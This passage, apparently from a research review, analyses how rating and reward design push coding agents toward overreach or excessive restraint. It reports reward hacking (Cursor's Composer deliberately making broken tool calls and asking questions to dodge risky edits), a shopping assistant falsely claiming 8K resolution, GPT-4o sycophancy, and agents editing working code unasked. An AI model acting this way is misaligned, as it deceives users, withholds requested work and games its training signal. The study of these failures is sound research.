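Raters favour the action when v is larger than d × c, but the user gains only when v is larger than c. In the bug example, suppose renaming the variable makes the code easier to read (v = 1) but breaks a colleague's unfinished work (c = 3), and one rater in five thinks of the breakage (d = 0.2). The raters see an average gain of 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, while the user loses 2. The raters' verdict would be correct if d were above v/c, which is one third here.

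With β at 0.1, that 0.4 would be enough for training to move an agent from renaming the variable half the time to renaming it 98% of the time.

Pairwise comparisons make the error harder to correct, because a click records which option a rater preferred but not by how much. A rater who misses the clash sees a gain of 1 and picks the rename, while one who notices it sees a loss of 2 and picks the plain fix. If everyone votes this way, the rename wins until half of the raters notice the clash, although its average estimate turns negative once more than a third do. When the share who notice, d, is 0.4, the rename gets 60% of the votes even though its average estimate is −0.2. Raising the cost c from 3 to 300 wouldn't change any votes, because the raters who notice the clash already vote against the rename.

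Raters do consider the future to some extent. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished work by how they expect it to continue, so raters with different expectations can prefer or reject the same partial result.

But what raters expect depends partly on what the agent shows them. Some agents' pull requests have descriptions that understate the scope of the change, according to *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026). A rater who reads only such a description is unlikely to notice the downsides of the changes it omits. The mismatch between description and code was severe in only 1.7% of pull requests, but those took 3.5 times as long to merge.

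### Costs that arrive after the judgment

Baumann and colleagues found that developers throw away much of an agent's code before saving the rest to a project. The problems a rater is most likely to miss come from the code that stays.

The person who reviews that code is often not the one who gave the agent the task. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Oversized changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Reviews less thorough than the developer wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%.

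In interviews for the same study, one reviewer described asking authors whether they had meant to include speculative additions, and often hearing that they hadn't. The survey can't show how much of the burden comes from such additions, because its questions covered AI-assisted coding as a whole, including the increase in pull requests. Only about 9% of the developers contacted took part, and most comparisons with the past are based on roughly 240 to 320 answers.

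Other reviewers report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents called low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers a minor issue or a major problem, including 25.9% who chose "major". But none of these studies timed the extra work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by the time they take. Writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, but rankings can't show whether the total time went up.

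Merge conflicts are another problem that can appear later. They happen when two people change the same lines and the version-control software can't combine the results. In *AgenticFlict* (2026), Ogenrwot and Businge simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests, and 27.7% conflicted. The rate was about 9.9% for pull requests that typically changed 2 lines, and nearly 30% for those that typically changed 25. Part of that difference may arise because larger changes involve busier parts of a project. The sample contained only pull requests that were still open or that maintainers had closed without merging, so these rates are probably higher than for agents' work in general. A rater would find a conflict hard to foresee because it depends on what colleagues are doing elsewhere.

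A rating given when an agent finishes its work can't take later repairs into account. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests for 30 days and looked for later ones that fixed something the first had introduced. They confirmed such a fix after 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the fixes came in the first week. Still, more than 96% of the agents' pull requests had no confirmed fix within the 30 days.

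Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as people's, but the rate of corrective changes was 46% higher for agents' code. Projects had about a 6% heavier maintenance burden for each extra 10 percentage points of work they merged without review.

Not all the evidence points to extra maintenance. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that developers modified agents' code later than people's in the same projects when every pull request had equal weight. At any given moment, an agent's line was about 17% less likely to change. The difference was no longer significant when every line counted equally, which let a few huge pull requests dominate. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same researchers,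 ran 88 versions of the comparison. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, the choice of method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, which works more independently, the conclusion depended on the method. The paper also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on its own data, where the result for corrective changes depended on how the purpose of each commit was classified.

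How long code survives is also a poor measure of whether an extra was worth having. An unused helper function can last for years because nobody has a reason to edit it, while useful code may change often because people build on it.

Some flaws also last because nobody gets round to fixing them. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checkers on 302,600 AI-written commits and found that 22.7% of the problems they could track were still in the latest version of the project. Most of the problems the commits introduced were signs of poor structure rather than errors. The figure does not show that AI systems cause more of these problems than people do.

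One of their examples fits the model closely. GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a script with a named constant, which is usually good practice, but never defined the constant. Someone skimming the patch would have seen an improvement, but the code failed when it ran, and a maintainer added the missing definition three weeks later.

Lost trust is harder to measure. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to rate AI responses and then rate them again about 44 hours later. Trust was the only quality whose ratings changed significantly, and most revisions lowered it. The evidence is weak, since the result only just reached significance (p = 0.045) and the study tested several qualities. The study also looked at responses from language models, not changes agents made to people's files.

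Raters have trouble weighing irreversible changes because serious harm is rare. Suppose an agent deletes old backup files without asking, which is convenient (v = 1) but has a 1% chance of destroying something worth 300. The average loss is 3, the same as for the rename. But in 99 cases out of 100 nothing goes wrong, so even a rater who checks a month later will usually approve.

### Rating a clarifying question by what follows

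Unlike the tidy rename, a clarifying question is inconvenient at first. The user has to wait and type a reply, and benefits only when the next answer fits better. Raters in HH-RLHF favoured immediate advice over a question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the usual way of collecting preferences encourages this preference. Raters compare only the next reply, and a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question.

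They instead judge the question by the conversation that follows. A simulated user with one meaning in mind answers the question, and the model then replies. The question earns credit if that reply is what the user wanted. This is repeated with simulated users who expect different answers, and either asking or answering directly is preferred, depending on which satisfies more of them. Ties go to the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

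Suppose four people ask about "football" and three mean the American game. A direct answer about American football satisfies three of them, so a clarifying question that leads to the right answer for all four is better. If all four had meant the American game, both options would satisfy everyone, and the tie would go to the direct answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on factual questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the main comparison, the models always asked a question before answering. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the final answers match the ones users expected.

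| Model | Before preference training | Questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | Questions ranked by the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Models that always answered directly scored between 21 and 25. Ranking questions by the answer that came later worked best for all three models. The ordinary reward model helped one model and barely changed the other two.

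But the two methods differ in more than the timing of the judgment. The reward model was general-purpose, while the later-answer method checks replies against known correct answers, much as the final test does. Both methods also ranked questions against other questions. The table therefore shows that later turns help identify good questions, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary raters undervalue asking a question at all.

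In a second test, the models could choose between asking and answering. Training on later-turn preferences raised their scores by 0.9 to 4.3 points, and the share of the time they asked questions rose from 12–43% to 56–61%. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version of these models on ordinary ratings, so here too it is unclear how much of the gain came from judging later. Rewarding questions can also backfire. Cursor found that its coding model, Composer, had learned to ask questions in order to put off risky edits.

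### Rating after the outcome is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let raters learn how a decision turned out before judging the advice behind it. In the main setting, a shopping assistant knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the assistant questions before buying one product or none. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

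A large language model acted as the rater and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. In one version it rated the conversation immediately, and in the other it first saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

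Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants with 200 people, each randomly assigned to one of the two. Each person received a requirement, talked to the assistant, made a decision and rated the experience. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
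|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An immediate rating would have put the worse assistant slightly ahead. In the model's terms, training on immediate ratings exploited raters' limited foresight and also reduced d, because the assistant controlled what customers believed about the products. Showing raters the outcome removes the incentive to shape those beliefs, since no claim by the assistant can change a television's resolution. An agent that summarizes its own changes has similar influence over what a rater notices.

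The effect may be smaller for coding agents, because a developer can read the patch, whereas these customers had no other way to check the facts. The participants were also playing a role and weren't spending their own money.

To rate a coding agent this way, developers would have to simulate what happens to its changes. They could merge the patch with colleagues' work, run the full test suite and have someone else extend the code. Tests take the least effort, and *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case in which they exposed an unneeded extra. One agent added an option to a table writer in Astropy, an astronomy library, in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In a second setup, after a reviewing model's question about what would happen if a user called a reading function separately, the agent added such a function and removed an existing setting. Its 32-line patch failed.

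Tests catch broken code but don't measure the time needed to review it or maintain it later. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying a backup, a single simulation of its consequences would also miss that harm 99 times out of 100. Raters could see rare harms if developers simulated each action many times and showed the average result.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI found that immediate feedback had helped to skew the training of an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

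OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies.

The checks before launch had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, whose ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the user data and later called this the wrong decision. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

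This case is less clear-cut than Liang and colleagues' experiment, since OpenAI released several changes together and called its explanation an early assessment. It also concerned the model's tone and advice rather than how much the model did. But users usually give a thumbs-up before they have acted on the advice, so OpenAI wouldn't have learned much about the consequences from more of these ratings.

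### When the benefit arrives late

Raters who judge on the spot can also undervalue extra work. Suppose a patch includes three unrequested tests, and the effort of reading them is a loss of 0.3 that the rater feels immediately. The tests have a 25% chance of catching a later bug that would cause a loss of 4, so they prevent an average loss of 1 and leave the user 0.7 better off. A rater who thinks of the future bug one time in five credits the tests with only 0.2 on average. To that rater the tests look like a net loss of 0.1, so the rater picks the patch without them.

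An agent's extra work may have benefits that a rater misses on the spot. In Goel and colleagues' study, the tests that agents added caught most of the planted bugs. Reviewers also want more testing than they get. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 40% of respondents said that at least half the time they saw pull requests without evidence of adequate testing. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* described responses whose practical value became clear only when they tried to use them.

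A rater who judges a result on the spot can overrate some kinds of extra work and underrate others. A refactor or an extra feature can look impressive in a patch but create more work later. A clarifying question may prevent a wrong edit, even though it is a nuisance when asked. Tests could be overrated or underrated, because a rater might see them as a sign of care or just as more to read. Wider permissions may not show in the result at all, so a rater who sees only the result has no reason to reward or punish them.

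It is hard to say which error is larger across real preference data, partly because delayed harms are easier to count than delayed benefits. Researchers can find the follow-up fix that a careless refactor required, but not the bug that an extra test prevented, so studies of what happens after merging miss part of the benefit of doing more.

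## What changes when doing nothing is one of the options scored?

When developers score inaction, an agent can learn to do less as well as more. Pairwise comparisons usually leave inaction out, so the winning output may still be worse than doing nothing. When inaction is scored, whether the agent learns to do more or less depends on how that score compares with the score for a failed attempt. Two systems from Cursor, a code editor, learned to do less. One learned to interrupt developers less, as intended, and the other learned to avoid work that users had asked for.

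### What a comparison leaves out

One developer in Tang and colleagues' logs asked why a slide was in landscape and wanted only an explanation. If a rater compares two agent runs on that request and both edited the presentation, a run with an edit will be recorded as preferred whichever one the rater picks.

A reward model trained on such records has the same gap, because adding any constant c to all of its scores for a request leaves the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged. If the two edits score 1.3 and 1.0, the model predicts that raters will pick the first 57.4% of the time. Scores of −4.7 and −5.0 give the same prediction, so they fit the data equally well. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that an edit was worth making. The constant doesn't affect training either, because in the exact solution described earlier it multiplies every output's probability by the same factor, e^(c/β),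 which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

An agent can still learn restraint from pairwise comparisons if some of the pairs contain a restrained output. For example, a rater can pick a reply that explains the slide and changes nothing. If no pair contains such a reply, the reward model fits the data equally well whether it scores that reply at 100 or at −100. The score then depends on what the model learned from other requests, where users may have wanted an edit.

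Reward models pick up some information about absolute quality, although pairwise training doesn't require it. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to choose the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many requests. People had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers then subtracted from each model's score for an answer its average score for other answers to the same request, and chose again. This left every ranking within a request unchanged, but the chosen answers were 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful for all six models, including three trained on pairwise comparisons. The original scores must therefore have carried some information about which requests had good answers.

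Ratings supply that information more directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without the added task of predicting the average rating of the answers to each request. With that task, the larger of the two model sizes chose answers that were 0.12 points more helpful, even though it ranked answers to the same request slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). But a helpfulness rating of 3 out of 4 doesn't measure how the answer compares with no answer.

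### Letting raters reject every option

A simple remedy is to let raters choose "none of these". Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the score of that choice at 0. The chance that a rater picks output i is then:

P(i) = e^(R(i)) / (1 + the sum of e^R over all the outputs shown)

The 1 is e^0, the weight of rejecting everything. If two edits score 1.3 and 1.0, raters should reject both about 14% of the time. If they score −0.7 and −1.0, raters should reject both about 54% of the time. In both cases, raters who do pick an edit pick the first one 57.4% of the time, so the two cases would look the same in ordinary comparisons. A score above zero now means that raters would usually choose the output over rejecting it.

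An option to do nothing helps most when a system writes many candidates and keeps the best. In a test based on film reviews, Rho and Lee found that unacceptable outputs got through more than twice as often with 32 candidates as with one. A version that withheld its output unless a candidate scored above a threshold cut those failures by 70%. File edits are very different from film reviews, but the problem is similar, because if all 32 candidate edits are unwanted, choosing the best one still produces an unwanted edit.

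HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, let raters say that neither answer was valid, but excluded those pairs before training. Changing how often rejections appear in the data also moves the zero point, below which an output counts as unacceptable. Suppose raters reject everything 10% of the time and a developer resamples the data until rejections make up 30%. Every output's score then falls by 1.35 under Rho and Lee's formula. An output that scored 1.0 would drop to −0.35 and count as unacceptable, although no rater had changed their mind.

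A rater who rejects every option may still want the AI to act. For example, someone who turns down two bug fixes may want a third. To learn whether raters prefer an action to inaction, developers have to offer inaction as an explicit option, such as "leave the code as it is".

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one output on its own, so it contains information about absolute quality that a comparison lacks. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to train directly on these ratings.

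KTO gives each output an implied reward r, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to write that output since training began. It compares r with a reference point z, the average of the same quantity over the model's own outputs. Training then tries to increase:

- σ(k × (r − z)) for an output with a thumbs-up
- σ(k × (z − r)) for an output with a thumbs-down

Here σ is the logistic function and k is a constant. A thumbs-up pushes an output above the reference point and a thumbs-down pushes it below. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every reward for one request changes these values if the reference point stays fixed, even though it leaves pairwise predictions unchanged.

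A thumbs-down can therefore discourage an unwanted edit even if the user never saw an alternative. But it doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. In the slide example, the agent might switch to a plain explanation or to a different unwanted edit. Also, the reference point is the model's typical output, so for an agent that always edits, it is another edit.

Inaction gets a fair score only if the agent sometimes leaves things alone and users rate it when it does. Such ratings are probably rare and skewed toward the negative, because users have a reason to click thumbs-down when a request goes unanswered but may not notice when the agent rightly leaves their files alone.

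Developers also choose how much weight to give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when the good examples had 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. If there is one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, each thumbs-up should count 10 to 15 times as much as each thumbs-down. They suggest giving bad examples more weight where avoiding harm matters most, as with toxic language. A developer worried about overreach could likewise give more weight to complaints about unrequested edits.

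The training method can also affect how much a model does. When Llama models skipped the usual stage of learning from example answers, DPO made their replies much longer, and they sometimes invented whole conversations. KTO kept the length about the same. This is evidence about the method rather than about thumbs-up data, because most of the experiments split preference pairs, marking the chosen output as good and the rejected one as bad. Even if both outputs were poor, the better one counted as a thumbs-up.

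### How likely must success be before acting pays?

Logs of accepted and rejected suggestions allow a clearer zero, because the developer can assign a score to showing nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a, a rejected one costs b, and silence scores 0. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion is worth p × a − (1 − p) × b on average. That is positive when:

p > b / (a + b)

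Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate this with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, which makes 25% the threshold for showing a suggestion. A suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.05, so the model should show it. At a 20% chance, the expected reward is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.05, so the model should show nothing.

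If silence scores s instead of 0, the threshold becomes (s + b) / (a + b). This is the gap between silence and a failed attempt, divided by the gap between success and a failed attempt. Adding the same constant to all three scores changes neither gap, so the threshold stays the same.

| Scoring | Success | Failed attempt | Inaction | Act if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong marking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
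| Cursor's illustration | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| Equal gain and penalty | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Heavy penalty for errors | 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| Inaction scored as failure | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |

The same kind of feedback can push an agent toward acting or toward doing nothing, depending on the score for inaction. If inaction scores no better than a failed attempt, any chance of success justifies acting. As the score for inaction approaches the score for success, acting is worthwhile only when success is nearly certain.

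The rule applies to answering questions as well as suggesting code. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it to explain why right-or-wrong marking, which gives a blank answer the same score as a wrong one, encourages models to guess. It proposes telling models the penalty in advance, such as 9 points for a mistake if they should answer only when more than 90% confident. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the popular scheme of +1 for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong answer fixes the confidence threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are.

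### Cursor Tab and other suggestion tools

Cursor Tab predicts a developer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and the developer accepts the prediction by pressing the Tab key. (SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November 2026; Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) In September 2025, Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Often the code doesn't reveal what the developer will do next, and a wrong guess is a distraction.

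GitHub Copilot had handled this problem with a separate filter. According to a 2022 analysis cited by Jackson and colleagues, a small statistical model used 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If its score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted the suggesting model to learn when to show nothing, so it trained Tab on users' decisions. The model tries varied suggestions, users accept or reject them, and training reinforces those that earned a high reward. The method needs feedback on the current model's behaviour, so Cursor released a new version and collected fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the option of jumping to another place in the code.

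The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the cut came from suggestions that users would have rejected. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

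GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which also predict a developer's next change. Each row below compares an update with the version it replaced. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept.

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
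| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub's first model had the opposite problem and often did nothing, even though it was trained on pull requests, which contain almost no cases where the right choice is not to edit. Pull requests also show only finished work, and the model tended not to edit unfinished code. GitHub then trained on recorded editing sessions from its own staff. After the tool launched, developers complained that it showed too many suggestions, so GitHub added more examples in which the right choice was no edit and tuned the threshold for showing a suggestion.

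A high acceptance rate isn't always a good sign, because a model can raise it by suggesting only obvious edits. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, which describes a rival editor's suggestion tool, gives this as the reason for holding the frequency of suggestions constant. Cognition aimed to increase the amount of code that users accept. With frequency fixed, the new model did more by suggesting larger edits, averaging 54% more characters per prediction at the same acceptance rate.

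It therefore matters how the reward treats size, as well as where it sets zero. Suppose a one-line suggestion has a 60% chance of acceptance and a five-line one has a 30% chance. If acceptance scores 0.75 and rejection scores −0.25, the short one averages 0.35 and the long one 0.05. If acceptance instead scores 0.75 per line, the long one averages 0.95. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that aiming for the highest acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, and that an early version of a later model learned to write overlong completions padded with comments. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

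No single level of eagerness suits everyone. Some developers told GitHub that its tool was too eager, and others said it should jump in more. Some of Cognition's users called a model "too aggressive" while others called the same model "not bold enough", and Cognition let users choose how eager it should be.

### Cursor Composer

Developers usually train coding agents on simulated tasks, but the person giving instructions is hard to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on real users' responses instead. Cursor releases a version, converts billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, updates the model and checks it on standard tests before releasing it again. A cycle takes about five hours.

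Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor was reporting on its own product and gave no sample sizes, margins of error or starting levels. The first figure is also ambiguous because an agent can raise it by attempting only safe edits, and Cursor doesn't say how many edits each version made.

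Cursor's accounts of what went wrong are easier to trust, since the company has little reason to invent them. For example, it had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. In effect, giving up scored zero, which is better than an attempt with a negative expected score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

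In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on its edits. The agent received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and to avoid over-eager editing. But a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse choice, and the share of responses containing edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward, after which editing stabilised.

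Cursor hasn't published the formula, but the threshold rule shows how this could happen. If a kept edit scored 0.05, a disliked edit −1 and a question 0, the agent should edit only when it is more than 95% sure of success. Scoring a question −0.5 would lower that threshold to 48%. A fixed penalty would also apply to useful questions, so the ideal penalty depends on whether the request was ambiguous. Scoring a question by how well the next answer fits, as Zhang, Knox and Choi did, avoids setting that penalty by hand.

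Tab and Composer also need different scores for inaction. Developers don't ask Tab for a particular suggestion, so when it suggests nothing they keep typing, and a score of zero is reasonable. A Composer user has asked for work, so doing nothing leaves the request unmet and should usually score below zero, though still above an edit that the user has to undo.

### Why training can miss the threshold

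Training a model with these three scores doesn't guarantee that it will follow the threshold they imply. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions, scoring correct answers +1 and wrong answers −1. They varied only the score for "I don't know". At −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model answered almost everything, as the rule predicts. At −0.9, it should have declined only questions it had less than a 5% chance of answering correctly, but the share it answered dropped abruptly. Raising the score to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 should have raised the threshold to 12.5%, 25% and 50%, but had little consistent effect.

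Models can learn to always abstain partly because of how a common training method compares answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose three of eight answers are wrong (−1) and five are "I don't know" (0). The average is −0.375, so training reinforces "I don't know", even if the model could have learned the right answer with practice. Once all eight answers are "I don't know", they score the same, so training reinforces none of them. *KARL* (2026) calls this abstention collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents it as a caveat to proposals that penalise errors to reduce guessing. Composer's falling edit rate looks similar, though Cursor attributes it to the reward function.

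Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the decision outside the model, as Copilot's old filter did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models only to answer accurately, then used a separate estimate of confidence to withhold doubtful answers. At the same share of questions answered, this gave an error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower on average than three methods that train models to abstain. Developers can also change the confidence threshold later without retraining the model.

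The threshold can also move during training, because the model's chance of success changes. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether short Python programs were correct. Answering "correct" always earned a small reward b, because that answer wasn't checked. Answering "buggy" earned a larger reward r, but only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail. If a model finds such an input with probability p, reporting a bug earns more on average when p × r is greater than b. In seven settings, including logic puzzles and maths questions with the same structure, no model above this threshold ended up abandoning the riskier answer.

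Some models slightly below the threshold also kept attempting the task, because practice raised their success rate. In one logic setting, all four runs with p × r at 0.95 of b recovered after an early fall. Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checked reward with a random one that was given equally often at the start, so improving brought no extra reward. Under the random reward, every run collapsed into the safe answer.

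Rewarding attempts too much caused the opposite error. When p × r was twice b, the two code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times b, they recognised only 45% and 52% of them and reported bugs in the rest. A coding agent with the same incentive would try to fix code that already works.

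## How often do current agents go beyond the request?

Current coding agents stay within the request in most ordinary sessions, but they often exceed it when the right response is to do little or nothing. In tests where the code already worked, they changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. In most tests they rarely take access or credentials that nobody gave them, though the rates are much higher in some tests that block the easiest way to finish the task. These figures come from finished agents, so they show the combined effect of all their training and the software around the model.

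### Code that needed no change

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a test built from 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent receives the original bug report for a project that already contains the developers' own fix. It should leave the code alone, though it can add tests, comments or documentation without penalty. Stale reports like these are common, since duplicates can make up up to 49% of a project's bug reports.

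The five models tested made needless code changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks. The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each one changed code that already worked:

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the task | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
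| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

To see why, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label what Sonnet did in each run. With no added instruction, Sonnet acknowledged the existing fix in 91% of the runs where it left the code alone, but in only 26% of the runs where it made a needless change. Most needless changes therefore came from runs where it hadn't recognised the fix. In 87% of them it fixed a similar problem that the report didn't describe.

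Sonnet sometimes edited the code even after acknowledging that the bug was already fixed. When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Sonnet acknowledged the fix in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%, so it did this in at least 14% of runs. That figure is approximate because the labels were right about 80% of the time. When the instructions said that changing nothing was acceptable, Sonnet acknowledged the fix about as often, in 81.0% of runs, and left the code alone in 80.5%. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference.

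Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias, but the results of another of their experiments don't fully fit that description. They took 150 tasks, applied a faulty patch from a weaker model and asked the agents to resolve the bug. The code still needed work, but Sonnet left it unchanged in 70.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The instruction that had worked best on finished code raised these rates to 81.3% and 93.6%. An agent with a general bias towards acting would have edited the faulty code too. The 150 tasks were probably harder than average, because the weaker model had failed them all. Still, the agents seem to be poor at judging whether any work remains, and they act on whatever the request implies.

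### Questions taken as instructions

A stale bug report is an unusual request that makes an agent more likely to edit. Most real sessions are less likely to lead to overreach. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, developers complained of overreach about eight times per hundred sessions.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to keep that realism while controlling the situation. They cut 100 real Claude Code sessions from the SWE-chat dataset partway through. An AI model then played the user and made up the results of commands while the agent under test continued the work for up to three more exchanges. An AI judge scored only what happened after the cut. Another judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals. The agents said they suspected a test in only 5 of 900 audits.

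The 900 audits covered three models in three scenarios. The judge scored overreach from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten audits received a 1. The averages were 1.53 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

The models differed much more when the user asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek in 15 and Terra in 6. In one case, the user asked why Kimi had let a failure pass silently instead of stopping the run. Kimi agreed with the criticism, edited three files and added another change that nobody had requested.

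A human check suggests that these counts are too high. One person reviewed ten of the question-only audits without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the reviewer didn't count. After weighting the sample to match the full set of audits, Lim and Neo put the judge's precision at 0.55, meaning the reviewer would have rejected almost half of the sessions the judge flagged. If precision were the same for every model, Kimi would have changed working code in about 17 sessions out of 100 and DeepSeek in about 8. Three disagreements are too few for a firm estimate.

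Lim and Neo kept the higher counts because their rule covered any change to a file. That is reasonable for measuring footprint, since the user still has to review an unrequested change to a document. But a question can also be a polite request. The researchers chose sessions in which the agent had written all of the code, and a user in such a session who asks why a page is slow may well want the agent to make it faster.

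### The software around the model

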